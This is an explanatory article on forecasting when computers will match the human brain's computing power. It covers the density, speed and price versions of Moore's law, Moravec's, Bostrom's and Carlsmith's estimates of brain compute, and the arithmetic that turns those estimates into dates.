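# Moore's law as a basis for forecasting brain-scale computing hardware

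## What Moore's law says and why it was used to date brain-scale computers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which Gordon Moore put at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. Moore, who later co-founded Intel, at first meant it as a forecast for a single decade. The growth continued for much longer, and people outside the chip industry began to use it to predict other things, including when a computer would be as powerful as the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, from the mid-1970s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 1990s, estimated how much computing a brain does, compared that with the computers of the day, and extended the trend to find when computers would catch up.

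A forecast of this kind gives a date for brain-scale hardware, meaning a machine that performs as many operations per second as a stated estimate for the brain. It does not cover whether anyone would know how to program such a machine, which researchers argued about from the start.

### Transistors, clocks and operations

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A voltage at one terminal determines whether current flows between two others. The output of one transistor can switch another, so engineers can wire transistors into circuits that add, compare and store numbers. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon on which a manufacturer forms many transistors and the wiring between them in a single process. Before chips, workers had to join separate transistors by hand.

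A processor, the part of a computer that carries out a program's instructions, works in regular cycles. Its clock speed is the number of cycles per second; one gigahertz is a billion cycles per second. Clock speed alone does not measure how much work a processor does, because one processor may need several cycles for an instruction while another finishes several instructions in one cycle. Forecasters therefore preferred to count operations per second (ops), a loose unit because an operation can be anything from a single addition to a more elaborate instruction. The early forecasters often used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and treated 1 MIPS as 10^6 ops. Engineers now more often use FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which counts arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part and depends on how many digits each number carries.

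A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Small differences in its doubling time lead to large differences in growth. Over ten years, a quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, while one that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 2^5, or 32. On a graph whose vertical axis rises by multiplication (10, 100, 1,000), exponential growth makes a straight line, which is easy to extend.

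### Moore's two forecasts and the 18 months he never gave

In 1965 Moore was working at the chip company Fairchild when *Electronics* magazine asked him to write about the next ten years of the industry. According to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, a history that draws on Moore's recollections, he plotted the component counts of existing chips, the largest of which held 50 to 60 components, and saw that the count had doubled every year. He extended the line for another decade. Moore opens the article, reprinted as an appendix to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), with the projection that by 1975 "economics may dictate" as many as 65,000 components on one chip.

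Processing a piece of silicon costs about the same however many components it carries, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. Past a certain point, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore plotted how the number of components per chip that minimized this cost changed from year to year. He was not forecasting the largest chip anyone could build or the speed of computers. In the Scientific American interview *Gordon E. Moore*, he recalled that he had been arguing that complex chips would be the cheapest way to buy a component ten years later, and that precision had not mattered to the argument.

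The forecast came true, and in a 1975 speech, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore explained why by splitting the growth since 1959 into its causes. The component count had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or 640 together. He credited the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which had eliminated area wasted on isolation structures and connections. He thought chip area and line width could keep improving as before, but that cleverness could add perhaps another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

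This was a better kind of forecast than the one Moore made in 1965. He reached the slower rate by asking what produced the trend and which of its causes would run out, which he could not have learned by extending the line on a graph.

The commonly quoted figure of 18 months comes from neither forecast. Moore attributed it to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. By Moore's account, House reasoned that the component count was doubling every two years and the transistors were also getting faster, so computer performance would double every 18 months. "I never said 18 months," Moore told Scientific American, but people continued to attribute the figure to him. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, states Moore's law as processor speed doubling every eighteen months, but later notes that it is unclear exactly what the law says. Over twenty years, Moore's two-year doubling gives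 about thousandfold growth, while House's 18-month doubling gives about ten thousandfold.

### Density, speed and price

Moore remarked that "Moore's law" had come to refer to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that looks like a straight line on semi-logarithmic paper. Tuomi notes in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that people turned a point about the cheapest way to manufacture chips into claims about processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. Estimating when brain-scale computers will arrive requires distinguishing three versions of the law. The density version is about the number of components on a chip, the speed version is about how fast a processor runs programs, and the price version is about how much computing power a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum buys.

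Transistor density and computing power per dollar can change at different rates. Suppose a chip has 100 million transistors forming one processor, performs 3 billion operations per second (ops) and costs $300, so that a dollar buys 10 million ops. Two years later, the manufacturer fits 200 million transistors into the same area and uses the extra ones for a second copy of the processor, running at the same clock speed. Density has doubled, as Moore's law predicts. But a program in which every step depends on the one before can use only one of the two processors, so it runs no faster. A program that divides neatly in half now gets 6 billion ops. For that program, computing power per dollar has doubled if the chip still costs $300, but hasn't changed if a more expensive factory has raised the price to $600. Computing power per dollar can also rise without any increase in density. If a competitor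 enters the market and the manufacturer halves the price of the old chip, a dollar buys twice as much computing without any new engineering.

For most of the law's history this made little practical difference, because smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper. Bostrom noted in the late 1990s that density and speed had so far been highly correlated, but he adopted the price version because computing power might in future grow by means other than shrinking transistors. The price version also suits the brain forecasts, because predicting when a brain's worth of computing will be available requires knowing what it will cost, not how many transistors are on each chip.

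### Estimating the brain and extending the line

To predict when computers will match the brain, a forecaster estimates how many operations per second the brain performs, measures what today's machines do, and extends the trend until the machines catch up. The forecaster also has to choose a budget. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, a short analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the timing of AI, lists four inputs to the forecast: the price of hardware, how fast that price is falling, how much hardware is needed to do the brain's work, and how much anyone is likely to pay.

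As a graduate student at Stanford, Moravec was writing programs to steer a vehicle using a television camera, but the university's computer, a PDP-10 mainframe of a type then standard in AI research, was far too slow. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) tried to measure the shortfall. He defined a system's "compute power" as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states it could move to next, divided by the time the move takes, which gives a figure in bits per second. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once a millisecond. Its compute power is then 40 billion bits per millisecond, or 40 × 10^12 bits per second.

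Moravec reasoned that in one microsecond the PDP-10 could execute one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations, which amounts to 27 bits per microsecond. He reduced this to about 8.5 million bits per second because many different sequences of instructions end in the same state. Dividing the brain's figure by the machine's gives nearly five million, which he called "about a million".

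Moravec also estimated the gap from vision. The eye takes in about ten images a second, each of about a million points. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as filtering an image, which implies 10,000 whole-image operations per second. A PDP-10 running carefully hand-written code needed at least 160 seconds for one. The ratio is 1.6 million, which he cut tenfold because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. The results for vision and for the whole brain are about thirty times apart. Part of that difference is expected, since vision is only part of what a brain does, but the numbers are also rough, and Moravec described his assumptions about neurons as "not unassailable".

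In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) gives 10^12 ops as his first estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. He says he wrote it up in 1974, after comparing switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits. A PDP-10 executed about a million instructions per second, so 10^12 ops is equivalent to a million PDP-10s.

The other half of the 1976 forecast is a price curve. A transistor cost $100 in 1950 and $1 in 1960, and by the mid-1970s the transistors in a pocket calculator cost a small fraction of a cent each. Moravec estimated that the price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years, counting gains in speed and reliability. At that rate, what a dollar buys doubles about every 18 months, the same pace as House's. He estimated that a buyer in 1976 could put together a small machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10 for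 $1,000. A million dollars would buy a thousand of these machines, and he needed a million of them, so the price had to fall a thousandfold to keep within the same budget.

At the usual rate of tenfold every five years, a thousandfold fall in price takes fifteen years, but Moravec predicted ten. He expected microprocessors to find a mass market in stoves, washing machines and cars, as transistors had in portable radios. He supposed that prices would then fall a hundredfold in the first five years and return to the usual tenfold in the next five. His date therefore rested partly on the long-term trend and partly on a guess that prices would briefly fall faster.

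Later he revised both the brain estimate and the machine he had in mind. His 2004 account and his papers of the time give this sequence:

| When he made the forecast | Brain estimate | Machine | Expected date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 10^12 ops | A million linked microprocessors, from an Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| 1976 | About a million PDP-10s (10^12 ops) | A million dollars' worth of processors | About 1986 |
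| End of the 1970s | As before | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 ops | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 ops | A $1,000 personal computer | The 2020s, or about 2030 |

The dates in the last column moved later mainly because Moravec changed his view of who would pay for the hardware, and less because the estimate of the brain's computing power rose. A hundredfold rise in the brain estimate is not quite seven doublings, or about ten years at 18 months each. Lowering the price from a few billion dollars to $1,000 takes more than twenty-one doublings, which adds over thirty years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) explained that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when there were already plenty of people, so humanlike machines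 would make economic sense only once their computers cost about $1,000. Bostrom, writing at almost the same time, started from the same 10^14 ops but asked when the fastest supercomputers would reach that speed, and got a date between 2004 and 2008.

### A date for hardware

Moravec believed that computing power was what AI lacked. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote in the 1976 essay, comparing AI with aviation before there were good engines. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, doubted this in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He wrote that nothing guaranteed that the current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, but allowed that the shortest path might well include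 Moravec's million-fold increase.

McCarthy also gave an arithmetic argument that is harder to dismiss. If seeing takes a thousand simple operations per image, and each takes a PDP-10 160 seconds, the machine could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If slowness were the only obstacle, he should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision on a single picture. He could not, which suggests that he lacked the necessary program as well as the computing power.

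Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), a later popular version of the essay, contains what amounts to a reply. His vehicle program needed several minutes of computing for each camera frame, and he could often judge a change only after tens of frames, so each trial took hours. He could not reasonably try ideas that would have slowed the program by another factor of ten or a hundred. On this view, researchers still need the right program, but faster hardware helps them find it sooner by letting them test more candidates. That seems right, but it makes hardware only one influence on when intelligent machines arrive, with a lag of unknown length, and gives no reason to think they will arrive at the same time as brain-scale hardware.

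Moravec continued to treat the arrival of brain-scale hardware and the arrival of intelligent machines as close together. He opened *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his 1998 book, with the claim that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". Bostrom separated the two more explicitly. He wrote that superintelligence "requires software as well as hardware", and he made a separate case for the software based on the prospects of neuroscience and of machines that learn. AI Impacts saw no consensus on how much hardware matters, but considered the arrival of human-level hardware a disproportionately likely time for human-level AI, so it wanted to know when that hardware would arrive.

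## How much computing the human brain is estimated to do

Most forecasts of brain-scale hardware are based on two estimates of the brain's computing power. Moravec estimated what a computer would need to do the retina's job and scaled that up to the whole brain, which gave 10^14 operations per second. Bostrom counted the signals that pass between nerve cells and got 10^17. Bostrom's figure is a thousand times higher, or about ten doublings of computer power, so the choice between them moves a forecast by ten years or more.

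Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the brain. When enough input reaches a neuron, its voltage crosses a threshold and it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along a fibre. The fibre branches and ends at synapses, junctions where the spike releases chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. The strength of this effect varies from synapse to synapse and changes as the brain learns. The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, according to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

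### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose it because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and because robot-vision programs already did something similar. It has about 100 million neurons and sends its output to the brain through a million fibres. He took each fibre to report an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and he took the retina to process about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

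10^6 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's estimated 1,000 MIPS by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second, for the whole brain.

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume. By his own counts, the brain has 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling the retina's 10^9 ops by neuron count would therefore give 10^12 for the brain, a hundredth of his figure. Volume may be the better guide, since a neuron with more connections takes up more room and plausibly does more computing, but Moravec does not argue for it. Bostrom describes the calculation as if Moravec had worked out the capacity of one neuron and multiplied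 it by the number of neurons in the brain, but that method would also give 10^12, not the 10^14 that Bostrom adopted as his lower figure. Carlsmith lists another retina-based estimate, by Ralph Merkle in 1989, that runs from 10^12 to 10^14.

The retina may also do more than a million edge and motion detections, though some evidence favours the simpler picture. Carlsmith cites a 2016 talk by the neuroscientist Markus Meister, in which a simple model's predictions of how the retina's output cells would respond to a film had a correlation of 80% with their real responses. The cells' own responses to repeated showings correlated at only 85 to 90%, so the model left little unexplained. But researchers have built neural-network models of these cells that need at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, a million output cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's estimate. That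 total is probably too high, because one network can share much of its computation among many cells. Carlsmith also gives these models little weight. Still, the vision programs of the 1990s may have done only the easier part of the retina's job.

Scaling up from the retina assumes that the rest of the brain resembles it. Bostrom considered whether the two differ in redundancy. The brain seems to have many neurons that fire together so that their signal stands out from the noise, and a program could leave out the duplicates. He saw no reason to think the retina more redundant than the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. If anything, he expected the retina to be less redundant, because edge detection is a low-level task that evolution has had more opportunity to optimize. If so, scaling up from the retina overstates the computing the brain needs. But this argument considers only redundancy,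 and the cortex may be doing a different and harder kind of work. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that an estimate based on early auditory processing also came to 10^14 ops. The agreement gives Moravec's estimate some support, but hearing is also a sensory system, and neuroscientists can describe the tasks of sensory systems better than those of the rest of the brain.

Moravec also used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's specialized chips were equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two players about equal. But nobody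 had measured that efficiency, and if the brain does 10^17 ops, an efficiency of one in 30,000 fits the match equally well.

### Counting signals at synapses

Bostrom's higher figure comes from multiplying four numbers:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17.

He rounded the result to 10^17 ops, which matters little given the uncertainty in the four inputs. He thought the true value could not be much higher, but redundancy might make it much lower.

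Moravec explains the gap between the two estimates by saying that they measure different tasks. Spreading 10^14 ops over 10^11 neurons leaves 1,000 ops for each, and he conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together. For example, a program that replaces a pocket calculator's adding circuit needs one instruction to add two numbers, while a program that simulates the circuit transistor by transistor needs a great many. But the programmer has to know that the circuit adds in order to write the first program.

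Nobody understands most of the brain well enough to replace its circuits with equivalents that need less computing. Bostrom acknowledged that this was true of the cortex when he wrote. He expected that by the time neuroscientists could assemble a working brain from simulated neurons, they would also know how to replace whole modules with less demanding ones. He also noted that if researchers can find those shortcuts only after building a whole simulated brain, the shortcuts will come too late to reduce the computing needed for the first human-level machine.

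The distinction is sound, but it explains less of the thousandfold gap than Bostrom thought. The larger part comes from his figure of 100 signals per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the calculation needs the average over all neurons, including the many that are nearly silent at any moment. Spikes use energy, which limits the average. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that puts the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second, and says that 10 is possible, but only if Lennie is wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

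If each synapse carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, the 5 × 10^14 synapses in Bostrom's estimate carry between 5 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^14 signals per second in total. That range includes Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second. A simulation that handles every signal individually might therefore need no more computing than Moravec allowed for his optimized programs, if each signal takes about one operation.

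Bostrom makes a different sort of mistake when he multiplies by five bits, because the number of bits determines how precise the arithmetic must be, not how many operations there are. Five bits can distinguish 32 values, and a processor can add two five-bit numbers in one operation. Five bits is a reasonable figure for precision. The estimates that Carlsmith collects for the strength of a synapse range from a fraction of a bit to about five bits, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. Standard floating-point numbers use 32 bits, so a FLOP/s figure for the brain may require simpler, less precise arithmetic than the same figure for a scientific computer.

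Converting the early forecasters' units to FLOP/s is a smaller problem. AI Impacts converted Moravec's 100 million MIPS using a relationship observed in real computers, MFLOP/s ≈ 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. This gives 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about a third of the 10^14 FLOP/s that results from counting each instruction as one floating-point operation.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used much the same method as Bostrom. In 1999 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second, which gives 2 × 10^16. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he adopted 10^16 calculations per second as enough to reproduce human intelligence. One of the book's calculations reaches that number from 10^14 connections and a reset time of five milliseconds. The reset time limits how often a connection can work, so this calculation, like Bostrom's, treats a near-maximum rate as the average.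 Kurzweil also gave lower estimates, based on reproducing the function of a brain region. A simulation of part of the cerebellum used 10^8 calculations per second for 10,000 neurons, or 10^4 each, which scales to 10^15 for the brain. A model of how people locate sounds gave 10^14.

Carlsmith finds at least nine authors who multiplied the number of synapses by firing rates, with results from about 10^12 to 10^17. Their figures differ mainly because they assumed different synapse counts and firing rates. All of these estimates depend on the same method, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

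### What a signal costs

For his own estimate, Carlsmith starts from the same multiplication but considers how much arithmetic a spike requires. In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse adds that synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which is one addition. But real synapses sometimes fail to release their chemicals, and their effect on the next neuron rises and fades over milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs for that rise and fall alone. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOPs as his high figure, to cover this and whatever else the simple model omits.

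| Input | Bostrom | Carlsmith |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synapses in the brain | 5 × 10^14 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 100 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Cost of each signal | 5 bits, counted as 5 ops | 1 to 100 FLOPs |
| Total per second | 2.5 × 10^17 ops | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s |

A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, even when it receives no input. The simplest models in common use need about 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond for each neuron. That is roughly 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes the currents through a neuron's membrane, needs about 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 for the whole brain. Carlsmith considers that more than the task requires and uses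 it as the high end of his range. His low end is 10^13, in case simpler operations or less frequent updates are enough.

Learning adds relatively little to the estimated computation. The brain grows new connections and builds new molecular machinery slowly, so a simulation would rarely have to compute these changes. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted compared learning in the brain to the standard method of training artificial neural networks, where the learning step takes about as much computing as running the network and so roughly doubles the total.

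Carlsmith concludes that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is a plausible range for the computing needed to match the human brain's performance on tasks. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. These are personal judgments, and his training is in philosophy. He spoke to more than 30 experts, but warns that the people he reached may lean towards low figures.

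Estimates of this kind give an amount of computing that would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, but the minimum could be lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has only one existing bridge to study. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might use fewer. Similarly, a program that does everything a brain can do might need much less computing than a simulation of the brain. The forecasters often wrote as if the brain had a single equivalent speed.

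### How much of the neuron to simulate

All these figures assume that a simulation can leave out most of the chemistry inside a neuron. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would cost to emulate the brain, that is, to reproduce its workings in software, at increasing levels of detail. Carlsmith and AI Impacts report these results, among others:

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
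| --- | --- |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of chemicals inside the neuron | 10^25 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the level of detail needed to emulate a brain to fall between individual spikes and chemical concentrations. Computing requirements differ by a factor of ten million across that range. The participants were not a representative sample of neuroscientists.

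Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for individual spikes is above Carlsmith's whole range, although both describe a network of spiking neurons. The difference comes mostly from how often they count a synapse as being updated. Sandberg and Bostrom assume the computer updates about 10^15 synapses a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. Carlsmith counts an update only when a synapse receives a spike, which happens at most once a second, so he leaves out at least 999 of every 1,000 updates. He also points out that their inputs, at 10 FLOPs per update, multiply to 10^19, not the 10^18 they give.

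Bostrom had already used a real project, Blue Brain, to estimate the computing power needed for a more detailed simulation. IBM and the Swiss university EPFL launched Blue Brain in May 2005 to simulate a column of cortex containing 10,000 neurons, with realistic shapes and working ion channels (the pores that let current through the cell membrane). The simulation was to run in real time on a computer performing 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. In his postscript that October, Bostrom wrote that simulating the entire brain at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 ops.

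His figure of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s does not follow from the numbers he gives. Dividing 22.8 × 10^12 by 10,000 gives 2.28 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron, and multiplying by the 10^11 neurons in his original paper gives 2.3 × 10^20, more than ten times his figure. His result implies a brain of about 10^10 neurons, and he does not explain the smaller count. The figure doesn't look like a misprint, because he also calls it two orders of magnitude above his earlier estimate and five above the fastest supercomputer of the day, and both comparisons fit.

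Even the corrected number is a poor measure of what a brain needs, because 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s was the speed of the computer the project planned to use. The column was to have between 10^7 and 10^8 synapses, so the machine had at least 228,000 FLOP/s available for each one, whereas Carlsmith allows at most 100. Bostrom treated the project as providing only an upper bound, and only if it succeeded. To provide that bound, the simulated column would have to do the same job as the real tissue, which is harder to establish than realistic electrical activity. Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, later estimated that a very detailed simulation of the whole brain would need 10^18 FLOP/s and a molecular one about 4 × 10^29.

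Physics gives some reason to doubt that the most detailed levels are necessary. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Sandberg calculated in 2016 that this allows at most about 2 × 10^22 such irreversible operations per second. An emulation at 10^25 or 10^43 FLOP/s would therefore use nearly all its operations to reproduce chemistry that the brain can't be using as separate steps of computation. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, but it is part of why he thinks requirements above 10^21 FLOP/s are unlikely. Estimates that treat individual proteins or the cell's internal scaffolding as processors reach 10^21 or more, and AI Impacts (2015) cautions that some of the published figures do not look credible even at first glance.

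Below that limit, the evidence is thin. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A shortage of computing power can't be the reason, because running the Hodgkin-Huxley model for all 302 neurons would take under 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, less than Moravec estimated for one retina. Researchers lacked knowledge of how the worm's neurons respond to their inputs, and without it they could not tell which details to leave out of a model that uses less computation.

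Better measurements might not be enough either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. The methods found patterns but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. This is a particular problem for Moravec's approach, which depends on knowing what a circuit does before replacing it.

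Experts reach different conclusions from the same evidence depending on where they start. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for proof that it needs more detail, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for proof that anything can be left out. Carlsmith leans towards the first group, which lowers his range. This seems a reasonable guess about how the science will turn out, since simple models already predict much of what neurons do, but nobody has tested it by building a brain.

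### Memory and communication

A brain simulation also has to store the state of every synapse and move signals between processors. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, which for 10^14 synapses comes to 100 million megabytes. This matched his speed estimate of 100 million MIPS, because computers had kept a ratio of one megabyte per MIPS for decades. Bostrom also thought one byte reasonable. He reasoned that simulating a synapse that stores one byte and handles 100 signals a second takes far more speed than storage, so anyone who could build a fast enough processor could also supply the memory.

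That argument depends on the same mistaken firing rate. If a synapse receives one signal per second or less, it needs at least as many bytes of memory as simple operations per second. One byte is probably too little, because recording which of 10^11 neurons a synapse leads to takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, and storing its strength takes more. Eugene Izhikevich faced this problem when he simulated a network on the scale of the human brain. Carlsmith reports that storing the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which Izhikevich did not have, so his program regenerated the network's wiring at every time step. This works for wiring that follows a rule, but it would not work for a copy of a particular brain, because the program would have to look up the connections.

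Communication within the brain is harder to express in operations per second. AI Impacts estimated the brain's power from communication alone, using traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how many links in a large network a computer can follow each second. Its estimate was between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. If brains had the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as computers, that would equal about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether they do, and there is reason to doubt it, because a synapse stores its strength in the same place where it acts on a signal, while a conventional computer has to move data between memory and processor. A computer with 10^15 FLOP/s of arithmetic may therefore be unable to run a 10^15 FLOP/s model of the brain in real time, because its processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

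## Turning a brain estimate into a date

Most forecasters set memory and communication aside and compared brains with computers on speed alone. That reduces the forecast to one line of arithmetic. Suppose a computer performs M operations per second today, and computers of its kind double in speed every D years. After T years they will perform M × 2^(T/D). Setting this equal to the brain estimate, B, and solving for T gives the wait:

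T = D × log2(B/M)

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the brain estimate to the machine's computing power. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, which take ten years at one doubling a year and twenty years at one every two years.

Forecasters disagreed about all three inputs. The two that describe computers are harder to estimate than they look, because D depends on which computers the forecaster measures and over which years, and M depends on who will buy the machine.

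### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching his lower brain estimate, 10^14, requires 67 times that speed, or 6.1 doublings. His upper estimate, 10^17, requires about 67,000 times that speed, or 16.0 doublings. He used doubling times of 12 and 18 months. The table adds 24 months, the figure Moore gave for components on a chip.

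| Brain estimate | Doublings needed | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | Dates Bostrom printed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^14 ops | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 ops | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 | 2015 and 2024 |

Three of his four dates are a year or two later than the formula gives. For the upper estimate, this is probably because he used the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17, which is 17.3 doublings away and gives 2015 and 2024. For the lower estimate, rounding the gap up to seven doublings would give the end of 2004 and the middle of 2008. Both discrepancies are small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

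These dates are for the world's best supercomputer. Bostrom allowed up to another decade before people working on general AI had a machine as fast. A decade is 6.7 doublings at 18 months each or ten at 12 months each, so over a full decade the price of matching the record machine would in effect fall by a factor of between a hundred and a thousand. The US government had just ordered a computer of 3 × 10^12 ops for $94 million. The same drop would bring that price to between $94,000 and $940,000, a plausible range for a well-funded laboratory.

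He also considered the effect of spending more. Doubling the number of chips would double the speed and roughly double the cost, but it would bring the date forward by only one doubling time. He concluded that even massive extra funding would buy a very modest increase in speed in the short term.

### What an error in each input costs

The date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, so even large errors in the estimate have a limited effect. A tenfold error is log2(10), or 3.3 doublings. That moves the date by 3.3 years if computers double every 12 months, by five years at 18 months and by 6.6 years at 24 months. Bostrom conceded in a footnote that finer timing inside neurons might raise his upper estimate tenfold, but added that this would delay the date by only three to five years.

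The argument is correct, and it explains why people who admitted knowing little about the brain still felt able to name a decade. It works less well when estimates differ by several powers of ten. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers 13.3 doublings, or twenty years at 18 months each. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, excluding the one for individual molecules, run from 10^15 to 10^25 FLOP/s, which is 33 doublings, or fifty years.

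The time to reach the target is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time shifts the date more when the target is further away. Lengthening the doubling time from 18 to 24 months adds half a year per doubling, which delays the date by three years if six doublings remain and by eight years if sixteen remain. At 18 months per doubling, the brain estimate would have to be about forty times higher to cause the same eight-year delay.

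### Which doubling time

Bostrom took a doubling time of 18 months from the usual statement of Moore's law and one of 12 months from what he called the most recent data points. Moravec reached similar figures using more data. He plotted the MIPS per $1,000 of 150 computers and calculators built between 1900 and 1997. He estimated that capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. The points curve upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so the growth was faster than exponential.

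If the rate has changed before, a forecaster has to decide which stretch of the past to extend. Moravec seems to have hedged. Personal computers in 1997 offered a little over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of his estimate for the brain, so they needed twenty more doublings to match it. At the 12-month doubling time he considered current, that would happen in about 2017. At 18 months, it would happen in about 2027. He wrote "the 2020s", and "before 2030" for home computers, but said the pace might quicken further.

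Tuomi argued in 2002 that there was no steady rate to extend. He found that transistor counts on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Then the counts jumped, partly because Intel had moved memory onto the processor chip. One Celeron processor introduced in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and its successor a couple of months later had 19 million. Most of the added transistors were memory, which packs more densely than the circuits that do the calculating.

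These figures show that growth was irregular, but the irregularities largely cancel over three decades. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one about every 24.5 months. Tuomi calculates that Moore's two-year rule overshoots the Pentium 4 by only about 10 million transistors, while an 18-month rule overshoots it by 1.4 billion. His transistor data are good evidence against an 18-month doubling time, but rather weak evidence against long-run exponential growth.

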